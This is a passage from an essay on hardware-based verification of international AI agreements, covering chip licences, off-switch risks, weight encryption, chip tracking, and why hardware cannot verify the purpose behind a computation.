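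There are several proposed ways to limit the danger that one government could switch off another's chips. The devices could produce records without enforcing anything. A licence from any one of several governments could be enough to keep the chips running, so that no single government could switch them off. Or the chips could have a "bill of rights", a set of basic uses that would remain available after a licence expired, which could include running an approved model with its safeguards. Baker and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which the host state issues its own licences and the verifier can see them but not veto them.

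These are serious replies, but each one takes away some of the supplier's power to enforce the agreement. If the licensed model always keeps running, an interior ministry has little to fear from failing an audit. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the flexHEG processors could block a chip unless it installed a firmware update every three months or so. This would be a less obvious off-switch, controlled by whoever had to approve the updates. A host state would want to settle who that would be before accepting the device, even in a version without licences.

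### Chips and purposes the hardware can't see

Special hardware can report only on the chips it is attached to, so it would not detect a second copy of the weights that a government ran on ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting the weights, as on a sealed server, so that only approved flexHEG devices can load them. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with inspections and cameras to confirm where they are.

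Encryption is more useful than chip tracking for a vault, because tracking works better against a huge hidden training project than against a small server running one model. Petrie and colleagues accept that some chips will always escape oversight and would rely on ordinary intelligence work to deal with them.

Purpose is the hardest thing to verify. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The hardware can record the search but has "no way of knowing" whether the person behind it wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. More generally, they state that a chip can't observe malicious intent. Hardware can distinguish a permitted use from a forbidden one only if the two involve clearly different computations.

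They suggest that receipts for training could include hashes of the data, so that a developer could show that all of it came from known, audited collections. This would work better for a fixed set of training documents than for a ministry's files, which change every day. Even if the same method identified the exact file an analyst had given the model, it wouldn't show whether the search was authorised.

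Petrie and colleagues expect that context to come from outside the hardware, through on-site inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, financial investigations and intelligence. Reliable receipts would still help once one of these sources produced a lead. If an official reported that coworkers had searched a journalist's messages on a particular day, an auditor could ask for that day's records and know whether any were missing.
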